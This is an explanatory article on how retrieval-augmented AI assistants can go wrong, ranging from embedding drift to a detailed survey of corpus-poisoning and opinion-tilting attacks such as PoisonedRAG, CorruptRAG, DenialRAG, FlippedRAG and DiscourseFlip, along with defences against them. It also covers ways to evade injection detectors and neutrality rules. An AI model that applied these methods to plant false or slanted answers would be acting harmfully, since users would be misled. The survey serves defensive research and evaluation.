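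Averaged over the five collections, the top ten results contained 62.6% of the relevant documents without correction and 66.6% after the drift was subtracted. These percentages are more informative than Vejendla's because they are based on documents labelled as relevant, not on agreement with another model.

Re-embedding everything with the latest version reached only 63.3%. It put questions and documents back in the same space, but the latest version had become somewhat worse at retrieval on the earlier collections. On MS MARCO, the first collection in the sequence, re-embedding did slightly worse than leaving the mismatch in place (53.6% against 54.2%). Goswami and colleagues also found that document embeddings had moved further than question embeddings (roughly 20° against 15° after one update, converting their figures to angles). They suspect this is because documents are longer.

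Re-embedding works only as well as the new model handles the old documents, so it makes sense to test that before deleting the old index. The result is not a general case against re-embedding, because all the versions came from one model trained in small steps. Subtracting a constant is unlikely to align the embeddings of two models trained separately.

### When words change their meaning

Retrieval can also drift when the model stays the same but people start using words differently. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* gives the examples of "corona" and "vaccine", whose usual contexts changed abruptly in 2020, and "Amazon", which once mostly meant a river and now often means a company. A model trained before such a change places a new question near passages that fit the old usage.

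Re-embedding the corpus with the same model doesn't help, since it would produce the same vectors. The model needs training on newer text, and the company then also has to deal with the version mismatch. However, the *Taxonomy* cites work in which models trained strictly in date order adapted to recent trends but got worse on older precedents. Mixing older examples into each batch of new ones reduced the problem.

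### Crowding and hubs

New documents can push a good passage out of the results without changing its score, as the new arrival did in the shop's top two. On average, the number that outrank the passage equals the number added times the chance that any one of them scores higher. If the shop imports 40,000 documents from a competitor and one in 10,000 outscores the returns policy on a given question, four documents move ahead of it. If the policy ranked second before, it now ranks sixth and is no longer in the top five.

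Some passages crowd out others on a great many questions. Researchers call this hubness and measure it by counting how many questions have each passage in their top-k results. With 10,000 questions, 50,000 passages and k set to 5, there are 50,000 places to fill, so the average passage appears once. A hub might appear hundreds of times, and many other passages then never appear.

A short calculation shows how hubs can arise without an attacker. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity of a passage **p** to M questions is:

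$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}=\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

where **q̄** is the average of the question embeddings. If questions pointed evenly in all directions, **q̄** would be close to zero and no passage would have an advantage. Questions put to a real system share a subject and a style, so they lean to one side of the space, and a passage that points the same way starts ahead on all of them. In the shop's corpus this might be a bland overview page that mentions returns, warranties and delivery but answers nothing in detail. The advantage needn't be large, given how close together the similarities were in the Mem0 tests.

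The *Taxonomy* also describes the reverse case, passages that no question can make rank first. This happens when a system ranks by dot product without scaling the embeddings to equal length. If one passage's embedding lies exactly halfway between two others, its score is the average of theirs and can never beat both. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes this problem, because each passage is then the best match for a question whose embedding points in the same direction, but it doesn't remove hubs.

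### Do retrievers favor machine-written text?

Language models write a growing share of the text that enters a corpus. This matters more if retrievers rank such text above equivalent human writing, as Dai and colleagues reported in 2024. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same preference in three of the retrievers from that study, then investigated its cause. They used Dai and colleagues' paired collections, in which Llama 2 had rewritten each human passage while keeping its meaning.

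The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, on questions answered from Wikipedia. The middle columns give the share of questions for which the human-written or machine-written version of the relevant passage ranked first.

| Training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| Without relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Then on MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Instead on human passages from the test's own field | 41.7% | 14.6% |
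| Instead on machine rewrites of such passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

MS MARCO is a large set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant, and developers widely use it to train retrievers. The retriever Contriever slightly favored human-written text before training on MS MARCO and favored machine-written text afterwards. Training on a different dataset shifted it strongly toward human-written text.

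Other models in the study gave less consistent results. After training on MS MARCO, they ranked the machine-written version higher in seven of eight combinations of model and collection, but some had become very poor retrievers. One placed the right human passage first for only 3% of scientific claims, down from 22%, so its rankings are little evidence of how a working system would behave.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which covers 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. A score of −0.10 means that, after weighting, 55% of the top five was machine-written and 45% was human-written.

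All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine-generated text on all 14 datasets, though nine of those 70 results could be due to chance. The strongest preference was −0.34, meaning machine-generated text took 67% of the weighted places. General-purpose embedding models and models trained without labels gave mixed results, and BCE, a widely used kind of general-purpose model, mostly favored human-written text.

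Huang and colleagues then trained three of the unlabelled models on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, the results moved toward machine text. The other eight started with a preference for machine text and ended with a weaker one. Some of these changes were large. On one dataset, Contriever went from −0.27 to almost zero. After training, 38 of the 42 combinations favoured machine text. The training seems to move retrievers toward a moderate preference for machine text, whether they start with a weaker or a stronger one. This fits the results of Xion and Nejdl better than it fits Huang and colleagues' own claim of a consistent shift toward machine text.

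Later work has confirmed the preference in retrievers trained in the usual way, but weakened the claim that it is built into neural retrieval. Someone choosing an embedding model can't know whether the model has this preference without testing it.

Why retrievers favor machine-written text is less certain. Huang and colleagues note that passages marked relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable to a language model than the rest, and to use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns these traits as signs of relevance will favor machine text by accident. But predictability alone accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in retrieval scores, since its correlation with them was no larger than 0.033 in size. When Xion and Nejdl compared pairs directly, the more predictable version scored higher about half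 the time, as expected by chance.

The embeddings give stronger support to the wider idea of a learned shortcut. Machine rewrites differ from their originals in a fairly constant direction, which partly matches the direction separating relevant from irrelevant passages. Removing it from each passage embedding reduced the preference on five datasets, though one retriever kept 10% of its original preference and another kept 67%. Changing the training examples also reduced the preference, moving the average score from about −0.10 to −0.02, but retrieval became less accurate.

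### Generated answers that return to the corpus

The tests with rewritten passages involve no obvious harm, because both versions contain the same information. The concern is generated text that contains mistakes and then becomes a source. For instance, a support agent might save the assistant's wrong answer as a help article. The retriever indexes the article, later answers repeat the mistake, and staff save some of those as well. A defence that looks for agreement between sources, as MIRAGE does, could then count several copies of one error as independent support.

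Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of loop in *Spiral of Silence* (2024), which Huang and colleagues cite in their warning about feedback. Over repeated rounds, they added generated answers to a question-answering system's corpus, and those answers consistently outranked human-written text. The simulation supports the mechanism, but how fast a real corpus would change depends on how much generated text people publish, whether anyone corrects it, and which retriever is used. The later studies found no uniform preference for generated text outside the models trained on relevance labels.

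Generated text can also create a slower feedback loop through the retriever's training data. Training Contriever on rewritten rather than human passages raised its machine-first results from 14.6% to 36.7%, and Xion and Nejdl warn that retrievers trained on a web full of generated text may come to favor it more. Their experiment covers only one round of training on entirely rewritten passages, so the size of the effect with a realistic mixture is unknown. A company can at least avoid the shorter loop, in which generated answers are stored and retrieved again, by labelling those answers when it stores them and keeping unchecked ones out of the index.

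## How can a few planted documents decide an answer?

A wrong help article that staff save by mistake can spoil the answer to any question that retrieves it. Someone who plants an article on purpose can choose the question, the wrong answer and the wording. *PoisonedRAG* was the first full study of this attack. In its main test, Zou and colleagues added five short passages for each target question to a corpus of 2,681,468, and the system gave their chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. That figure depends heavily on what else the retriever finds. Some later tests produced much lower rates, while others produced rates nearly as high with a single passage.

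### The attacker's problem

Zou and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then looks for the set of planted passages Γ that maximises:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\right]$$

Here D is the original corpus, Γ is the set of planted passages, and E(Qᵢ; D∪Γ) is the set of top-k passages retrieved for question Qᵢ from the two combined. The whole expression is the attack success rate.

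The attacker can't solve this problem directly without seeing the corpus and having access to the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore work on the retrieval condition and the generation condition separately.

A single planted passage meets the retrieval condition if it outscores the kth-best legitimate passage. In the shop's corpus, where k was 2 and the best legitimate scores were 0.90 and 0.80, it would need a score above 0.80. Lower-ranked passages make no difference, so a large corpus gives little protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21,015,324 passages from Wikipedia, it still succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions.

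To meet the generation condition, they had a language model write a short text supporting the false answer, then checked whether a model that read only this text would give that answer. This check only approximates what the attacker needs, because a text that produces the false answer on its own may fail to do so when the model also reads a correct text.

The two conditions can also conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer. Each planted passage therefore has one part that matches the question and another that supports the false answer.

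### Why one condition isn't enough

Zou and colleagues compared their attack with passages that met only one of the conditions. They used three sets of questions: Natural Questions (real Google searches answered from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one page), and MS MARCO. For each attack, they planted five passages per question. The retriever returned five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers.

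| Planted text | Share of the top 5, Natural Questions | Success, Natural Questions | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the question, argues nothing | 100% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Tuned to sway a model, ignores retrieval | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Persuasive false text | 48% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% | 99% | 91% |

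In the top two rows, the planted text filled almost all the places for retrieved text in the prompt but almost never produced the false answer. The third row shows the opposite failure, where planted text can't affect the answer because it never reaches the prompt.

The persuasive false text often matches the question fairly well because it is about the right subject, even though nobody designed it to match. On Natural Questions, it filled about half of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, it filled 99% of the places and always succeeded, so the extra matching part added nothing there. An ordinary false article can therefore meet both conditions without any technical effort, particularly when few genuine passages closely match the question.

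Knowing the retriever's parameters helped surprisingly little. The white-box attack had a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, the same as the black-box attack, and did slightly worse on HotpotQA, with 94% compared to the black-box attack's 99%. Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning the text to the retriever slightly damaged its meaning. A company shouldn't expect much protection from keeping its choice of retriever secret.

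### How many of the passages must be false?

With five planted passages and k set to 5, almost all the text the model received was planted. The 97% result is therefore close to a test of how a model answers when all of its retrieved text is false. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages among the five to test prompts that mixed planted and genuine text.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
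|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attacker can decide an answer by planting only a minority of the retrieved passages. One false passage among five decided about half the answers. Retrieving more passages adds genuine ones, but on HotpotQA, attacks with five planted passages among fifty still succeeded 41% of the time.

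The damage was also limited to the targeted questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, the black-box attack put a planted passage in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that monitors its assistant's average accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

These tests used language models from 2023, including PaLM 2, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so nobody can repeat the main experiment exactly. The success rates are best treated as historical results, but the reasoning behind the two conditions doesn't depend on the model.

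### A later benchmark with lower success

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 13 attacks and 7 defences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 62% of the test questions from Natural Questions, compared with 81% for both HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

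The figure was lower because the persuasive part of the planted passages had become weaker. Retrieval still worked, with planted passages filling 96% of the top five results. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the false texts, and it often failed to produce a convincing one within the permitted number of tries. Success rose to 79% when GPT-4 wrote them and to 84% when GPT-4.1 did. The model that answered the questions mattered less. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, four answering models gave the false answer 81 to 84% of the time.

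An attacker can choose the better model to write the documents, so the 62% reflects GPT-4o-mini's limits at writing false documents more than any safety in the system. But the choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap. When GPT-4 both wrote the documents and answered the questions, the rate was 80% in the benchmark, while Zou and colleagues reported 97%, or 92% when people graded the answers. Differences in the questions, the prompt and the version of GPT-4 may account for the rest.

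Planted passages that simply ordered the model to give the false answer also did better in the newer test, succeeding on 94% of Natural Questions, compared with 62% in the original study. Such passages don't require a skilled writer. All ten newer models tested were vulnerable to some degree, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the others, especially when the attack aimed at a specific false answer.

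### Adding correct passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on corpora with more correct text. They had GPT-4o-mini write passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, and added 5 or 30 per question. The table shows how often the attack then succeeded. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD contains questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles.

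| Questions | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Part of the drop comes from crowding, which also pushed the exception for opened boxes out of the shop's top two. On Natural Questions, planted passages made up 96% of the top five with no additions, 48% with 5, and 19% with 30.

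Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though. At a 48% share, an average of 2.4 of the five retrieved passages were planted. Zou and colleagues had found success rates of 76% with two planted passages and 84% with three, but the benchmark's rate was 11%. The weaker forger accounts for some of this difference, but the other passages in the prompt had probably changed too. In the original corpus, only one retrieved passage supported the correct answer for most questions, so the other honest passages were mostly irrelevant and didn't contradict the false answer. In the expanded corpus, several retrieved passages contradicted the planted ones.

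This suggests that planting an answer is easiest on an obscure subject, where at most one honest page gives the right answer. Adding honest passages is a less convincing defence than Zhang, Xin and colleagues imply when they call it simple and effective, because they knew which questions the attacker would target and worded every added passage to match its question, much as the attack does.

A company could do this for its most common questions. But thirty near-copies of the returns policy would fill the top five results and push out passages about exceptions. If the policy changed and staff missed a few copies, the system could still retrieve the outdated text.

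### One passage against several correct ones

PoisonedRAG plants several passages per question, which requires more access and leaves more planted text to detect. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one passage per question. They first checked how much correct evidence a single planted passage would have to compete with, using 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most of these questions, fewer than three of the top five retrieved passages supported the correct answer.

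CorruptRAG plants a single passage, which can't outnumber the accurate ones, so the attack tries to discredit them. The planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. If the model follows this claim, it treats every accurate passage in the prompt as outdated. One version of the attack uses fixed wording, and in another a language model rewrites the text to read like ordinary prose.

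Across three sets of questions and four GPT models, CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 98% of the time, compared with 48 to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one passage. CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, but that is easy for most public questions, and the attacker may be able to ask the system beforehand.

The attack exploits a preference for recent information that is useful when the documents are trustworthy. Developers want a model to prefer a new policy to an old one, and some prompts tell it to do so. Ahmed and colleagues had already found that falsely labeling a passage as current can mislead a model. An attacker can easily manipulate a system that relies on a passage's own text to judge whether it is recent. An effective date from a trusted record would be much harder to fake.

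CorruptRAG also evaded a check for injected instructions. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of passages containing a direct instruction to give a false answer, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. It also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that their text doesn't work as an instruction. The results are at least evidence that a defence against prompt injection can't be relied on to stop false claims.

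Evidence is mixed on whether adding more correct text would stop CorruptRAG. In the paper that introduced CorruptRAG, adding correct text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. In the later benchmark, adding 5 passages per question reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG's fixed-wording version from 89% to 14%, and of its rewritten version from 88% to 50%.

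The fixed wording's results fell steeply largely because its passages were rarely retrieved, taking only 7% of the top five places. Five of the benchmark's eight researchers, including the lead author, Baolei Zhang, also worked on CorruptRAG, so neither set of results is an independent check on the attack, though the benchmark's results are not favorable to it.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) take the same idea further in *DenialRAG*. Their attack uses a single passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason for preferring the false one. They argue that earlier attackers mostly avoided naming the correct answer, for fear that this would make the model more likely to give the answer it had learned in training.

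The fear that planted text will give away the correct answer has some basis. In one failed attack by Zou and colleagues, the false answer named the "sulfate ion", but the planted text mentioned in passing that this was normally known as the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". But DenialRAG differs less from earlier attacks than its authors suggest, since CorruptRAG's text also states the correct answer to dismiss it.

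Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other single-passage attacks on eight language models from four vendors. DenialRAG had the highest success rate on all three sets of questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model, but other attacks did better against some of the other models. How quickly attacks lost strength from one group of models to another also depended on the kind of attack. When the researchers removed parts of the DenialRAG passage one at a time, they found that the explicit denial mattered most. A company that tests its system against only one attack, or tests an attack on a model it doesn't use, could easily misjudge its risk.

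In Ahmed and colleagues' work on outdated guidance, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, gave up most of its correct medical answers when told to follow an outdated text. This is related evidence, not an estimate of how often poisoning would succeed, because the test included no attacker and no correct passage alongside the outdated one.

### What the attacker gets for free

All of these tests give the attacker advantages a real attacker may lack. The attacker knows the target question and can usually tailor the passage to its exact wording. Real customers phrase the same question in many ways, but this is a modest obstacle. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, the success rate of their black-box attack fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks weakened in longer conversations, probably because the system rewrites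 each question to include what came before.

The researchers also give the attacker guaranteed write access by placing finished passages directly in the corpus. On a real website or wiki, an editor might revert the change before the software collects the page, or the software might never collect it. Chunking could also split the planted text or join it to surrounding paragraphs, which would change its embedding.

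Most of the questions have short factual answers, so it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded. Pushing an answer toward one side of a debate is a different task and is measured differently.

The tests may make the attack look harder than it is, because a real attacker could choose more believable false answers than some of those tested. Language models chose the test answers, often at random, and some are implausible. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the false answer names diamond as the most stable mineral at the Earth's surface.

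The scoring method adds further uncertainty because Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the model's response. In one case, the planted text said that John Williams composed the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in our reality, and the automatic check still counted the response as a success.

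Human grading changed the rates for Natural Questions by at most eight percentage points, but the effect could be larger for DenialRAG, which uses the same kind of scoring. A model that reads DenialRAG's passage might well mention both answers and warn the user about the conflict, and the check would still count this as a successful attack.

Most of these rates also come from about 100 questions. If an attack succeeds on 62 of 100, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%, so a small difference between two attacks' success rates may be due to chance.

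### Passages with other aims

Some attackers may not care which wrong answer the system gives. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can construct meaningless strings that act as artificial hubs, so the retriever returns them for many unrelated questions.

Zou and colleagues used the method as a comparison. It produced the meaningless text in the table above, which succeeded only 1 to 3% of the time. This text can still do harm by crowding out useful passages, even though it can't make the model give a false answer the attacker chose.

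A blocker document makes the system refuse to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov introduced the idea in 2024. An attacker could use a blocker to hide a bad review or a safety warning without inventing a rival claim. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, three kinds of blocker made the system decline to answer 59 to 87% of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With 5 correct passages added per question, the rates fell to between 1 and 5%. Blockers are probably easier to counter than planted false answers because they give the model no alternative answer, so one good passage can be enough.

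Other attacks aim to block every question that contains a particular word, such as a company's name. Their success depended on how the retriever computed similarity. With cosine similarity, an attack called BadRAG blocked 35% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that contained its trigger, and another, Phantom, blocked none. With the dot product, BadRAG blocked 81% and Phantom blocked 97%. Longer embeddings can also produce higher dot products, so an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer, unless the system scales all embeddings to length 1.

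### Seven defences in the same test

Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran each attack against seven defences. The table shows their results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, and a blocker text written by a language model.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG succeeds | Blocker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 87% |
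| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 97% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 60% | 27% | 89% | 88% |
| Filter for long embeddings | 61% | 27% | 89% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 1% |

Neither of the simple filters made much difference. The planted text reads naturally because a language model wrote it. The benchmark used cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so the attacker had no reason to produce long embeddings.

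InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and to use its own knowledge if they seem unhelpful or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows before combining that with the passages. Both almost eliminated the blocker's effect but did much less against false answers. A model can readily answer from memory when the passages don't provide an answer, but choosing between its memory and the passages is harder when several of them agree on something false.

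RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then combines the results. The method assumes that most passages are trustworthy, so the benchmark is a harsh test of it, because nearly all of the top five passages were planted. RobustRAG might do considerably better against a single false passage.

TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes suspicious groups, and has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. It looks by far the best defense, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that it often removed every passage, even when none had been planted. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, it answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for ordinary RAG without an attack. In most other settings, the gap was more than 20 points.

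The model could still answer so many questions because they concern public facts, which it had largely learned in training. A model won't have learned one shop's returns policy that way. If the filter removed every passage about the policy, the customer with the laptop would get a guess or no answer.

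## How can planted documents tilt an opinion?

When the shop's assistant gives the wrong return period, anyone with the current policy can show that the answer is wrong. No document can settle whether a town should close its main street to cars, so a good answer sets out the main arguments on each side. An answer that leaves out one side can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

This also weakens defences that rely on agreement between passages. RobustRAG, which generates a separate answer from each passage and then combines them, can outvote a false answer that only one passage supports. But if an attacker has filled the results with passages from one side, the vote favours that side.

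### A one-sided selection of true passages

Suppose a corpus contains seven passages, all true, and the system retrieves five of them when someone asks whether the town should close its main street. The attacker edits only the last two passages, adding to each a sentence worded much like the question so that the system retrieves both.

| Passage | Side | Score before | Score after | In the top 5 before? | In the top 5 after? |
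|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby town gained shoppers | For | 0.86 | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| Road injuries fell | For | 0.84 | 0.84 | yes | yes |
| The air got cleaner | For | 0.81 | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| Deliveries took longer | Against | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Disabled residents lost parking | Against | 0.79 | 0.79 | yes | no |
| Buses ran faster | For | 0.78 | 0.85 | no | yes |
| Most residents liked a trial closure | For | 0.77 | 0.83 | no | yes |

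The results go from three for and two against to five for, although nobody has deleted the objections or written anything false. A model that summarises these five passages will probably recommend the closure, unless it adds the objections from its own knowledge. The same imbalance can arise without an attacker if most of the corpus favours one side or the question is slanted.

### Measuring a shift in stance

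The stance of an answer is the position it takes on the question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, score an answer 0 if it opposes the proposal, 1 if it is neutral and 2 if it supports it. They then measure how far the answers move in the attacker's direction, which they call the average stance variation (ASV). For n questions, this can be written as:

$$\text{ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t\,(s_i'-s_i)$$

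Here sᵢ is the score of the answer to question i before the attack and sᵢ′ is the score afterwards. The factor t is 1 if the attacker wants support and −1 if the attacker wants opposition.

Suppose an attacker wants support on four questions, and the scores go from 1, 1, 0 and 2 to 2, 1, 1 and 1. The changes are +1, 0, +1 and −1, so the ASV is 0.25. Two of the four answers moved toward the target, so the success rate is 50%. The success rate seems more alarming because it doesn't subtract anything for the answer that moved away from the target.

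Some shifts in opinion happen without an attack, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues asked an unaltered system the same questions twice, 7 to 10% of the answers counted as attack successes. The ASV stayed between −0.03 and 0.07, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

The language model Qwen2.5-72B assigned the stance scores. The paper justifies this choice by the model's size, but a comparison with human labels would be stronger support.

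### Promoting one side on a single question

FlippedRAG is an attack for someone who can query a RAG system and edit some of its documents but can't see the retriever. The attacker first gets the assistant to copy out the passages it has retrieved, which show what the hidden retriever ranks highly. The attacker then uses these passages to train a public model to rank in a similar way. Using this model, the attacker can find a short addition that will raise a document's rank, then put it at the start of real documents that argue for the desired side.

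Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against proposals. They altered three to ten documents per topic, and the system passed the top three passages to Llama-3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B or Vicuna-13B, all open models from 2023 and 2024. The table averages their results over the three models and both directions.

| Retriever | Answers moved toward the target | Average shift (ASV) |
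|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 47% | 0.57 |
| ANCE | 47% | 0.50 |
| Co-Condenser | 37% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 35% | 0.30 |

The paper reports an average opinion shift of about 0.46 points, or 23% of a two-point scale, and the figures in its table average slightly less. The 50% shift claimed in the abstract is therefore an overstatement. The most recent retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, was also the hardest to manipulate. With only 30 topics, a single answer changes a success rate by more than three percentage points. The paper also gives both 53% and 63% for what appears to be the same test.

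An attacker can tilt answers without imitating the retriever. PoisonedRAG, which requires no knowledge of the retriever, moved answers slightly further than FlippedRAG in a comparison using Contriever and Llama-3. The shifts were 0.76 versus 0.70 toward support and 0.83 versus 0.70 toward opposition. A company therefore gains little by stopping the assistant from copying out passages.

The imitation mainly helps the attacker avoid detection. A simple spam detector, at a setting that wrongly flagged 7% of clean documents, caught 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents but only 25% of FlippedRAG's.

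FlippedRAG's success rate understates how much the RobustRAG defense helped. With the defense in place, the attack still moved 40 to 47% of the answers toward the target, but the average shift fell from 0.70 to about 0.3.

### Every question on a topic

People rarely ask about a topic in the exact words an attacker expects. One person might ask whether binge-watching is relaxing, and another whether it is addictive. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to influence the answers to all such questions about a topic with the same few documents. They used more than 80 ProCon.org topics and had GPT-4o write up to 40 varied questions about each.

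Their method uses a language model to edit up to about a fifth of the document's text, adding subjects that many of the questions share while keeping the document on the chosen side. It then adds a short string of words tuned on a public ranking model. In the main tests, the researchers altered the five documents on the desired side that were least relevant to the topic, a harder task than a real attacker would face. In one test, the share of the top three passages that favored the attacker's side still rose from 43% to 70%.

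With Contriever as the retriever, the reported shift in the answers was 0.48 to 0.50 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, this version of the ASV ignores the direction of each change, so it would give 0.75 instead of 0.25 in the four-question example above. Answers from the unaltered system already differed by about 0.24 between runs, so the attack added only about 0.25 points, or an eighth of the scale. By the same calculation, PoisonedRAG added 0.09 to 0.14.

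Subtracting the ordinary variation is only a rough correction. A signed average would have shown directly how far the answers moved toward the attacker's side. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack became stronger when the researchers altered the most relevant documents instead, and the added shift rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

### Related topics that nobody is guarding

A company that expects manipulation on a sensitive subject may tell its assistant to stay neutral on it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that works around such a rule in *DiscourseFlip*. In their example, an attacker who wants people to believe in an AI stock bubble targets questions about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. A rule that covers only questions about an AI bubble doesn't apply to these related questions.

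The 40 main topics came from ProCon.org and Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages. A language model listed related subjects for each topic and wrote a question about each one, 5,843 questions in total. The corpus held 679,402 passages from web searches.

The attacker could plant ten documents per main topic. A program run by a language model wrote persuasive text that covered as many related subjects as possible, and tested it on stand-in models. The attack went beyond selecting honest documents, because the program by design replaced cautious wording with absolute claims and so could exaggerate even when it started from real facts.

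The table shows the results of attacks meant to push answers toward opposition. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers from the top five passages. The paper reports the average shift as a percentage, and the table's values are based on the assumption that 100% means one point on the two-point scale.

| Retriever | Attack | Planted text in the top 5 | Answers moved toward the target | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
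| BGE | DiscourseFlip | 39% | 33% | 0.26 |
| BGE | Topic-FlipRAG | 24% | 13% | 0.11 |
| DPR | DiscourseFlip | 21% | 17% | 0.11 |
| DPR | Topic-FlipRAG | 8% | 7% | 0.03 |
| Qwen-Embedding | DiscourseFlip | 13% | 14% | 0.08 |
| Qwen-Embedding | Topic-FlipRAG | 1% | 5% | 0.01 |

Topic-FlipRAG had almost no effect with Qwen-Embedding because its documents were hardly ever retrieved. The comparison is a little unfair because Topic-FlipRAG had to cover a much wider range of questions than its designers intended. About 5% of the answers in the same row moved toward the target even though planted text reached only 1% of the questions, so some of the movement is random, probably including part of DiscourseFlip's 14%.

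When the researchers told the model to stay neutral on the main topic, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its original coverage (the share of answers moved toward the target) and 45% of its average shift. That is a useful reduction for such a simple measure, but a substantial part of the attack's effect remained. Extending the rule to every related subject could make the assistant evasive about ordinary questions on Microsoft.

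The conditions also favored the attacker in other ways. The answering models were "abliterated", meaning modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and were instructed to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth. In the tests of outdated guidance by Ahmed and colleagues, a milder instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the losses of two small models, so an assistant with ordinary instructions would probably shift less. It is also uncertain how much the related answers matter, because a gloomy answer about one company's shares needn't change anyone's view of the whole market.

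### A test where the earlier attacks barely worked

The three papers above share most of their researchers. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, compared FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG with its own method on ProCon.org questions and found that the earlier attacks had little effect. Without an attack, 6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were negative in tone. The earlier attacks raised this to at most 10%, while Confundo raised it to 60%. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

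Hu and colleagues suggest that the earlier attacks' documents either weren't retrieved or had little influence on a model that tends to give balanced answers. Their system also split documents into passages of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words). FlippedRAG adds its text at the start of a document, so if splitting separates that text from the argument, the addition may raise the rank of the opening passage without changing the argument's rank.

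Confundo trains a small language model to write short texts that still work when chunking splits them or when users reword the question. Its success suggests that a model's tendency to give balanced answers is limited protection against text written to overcome it. But the attack uses newly written text, so the result doesn't show that promoting real documents would work as well.

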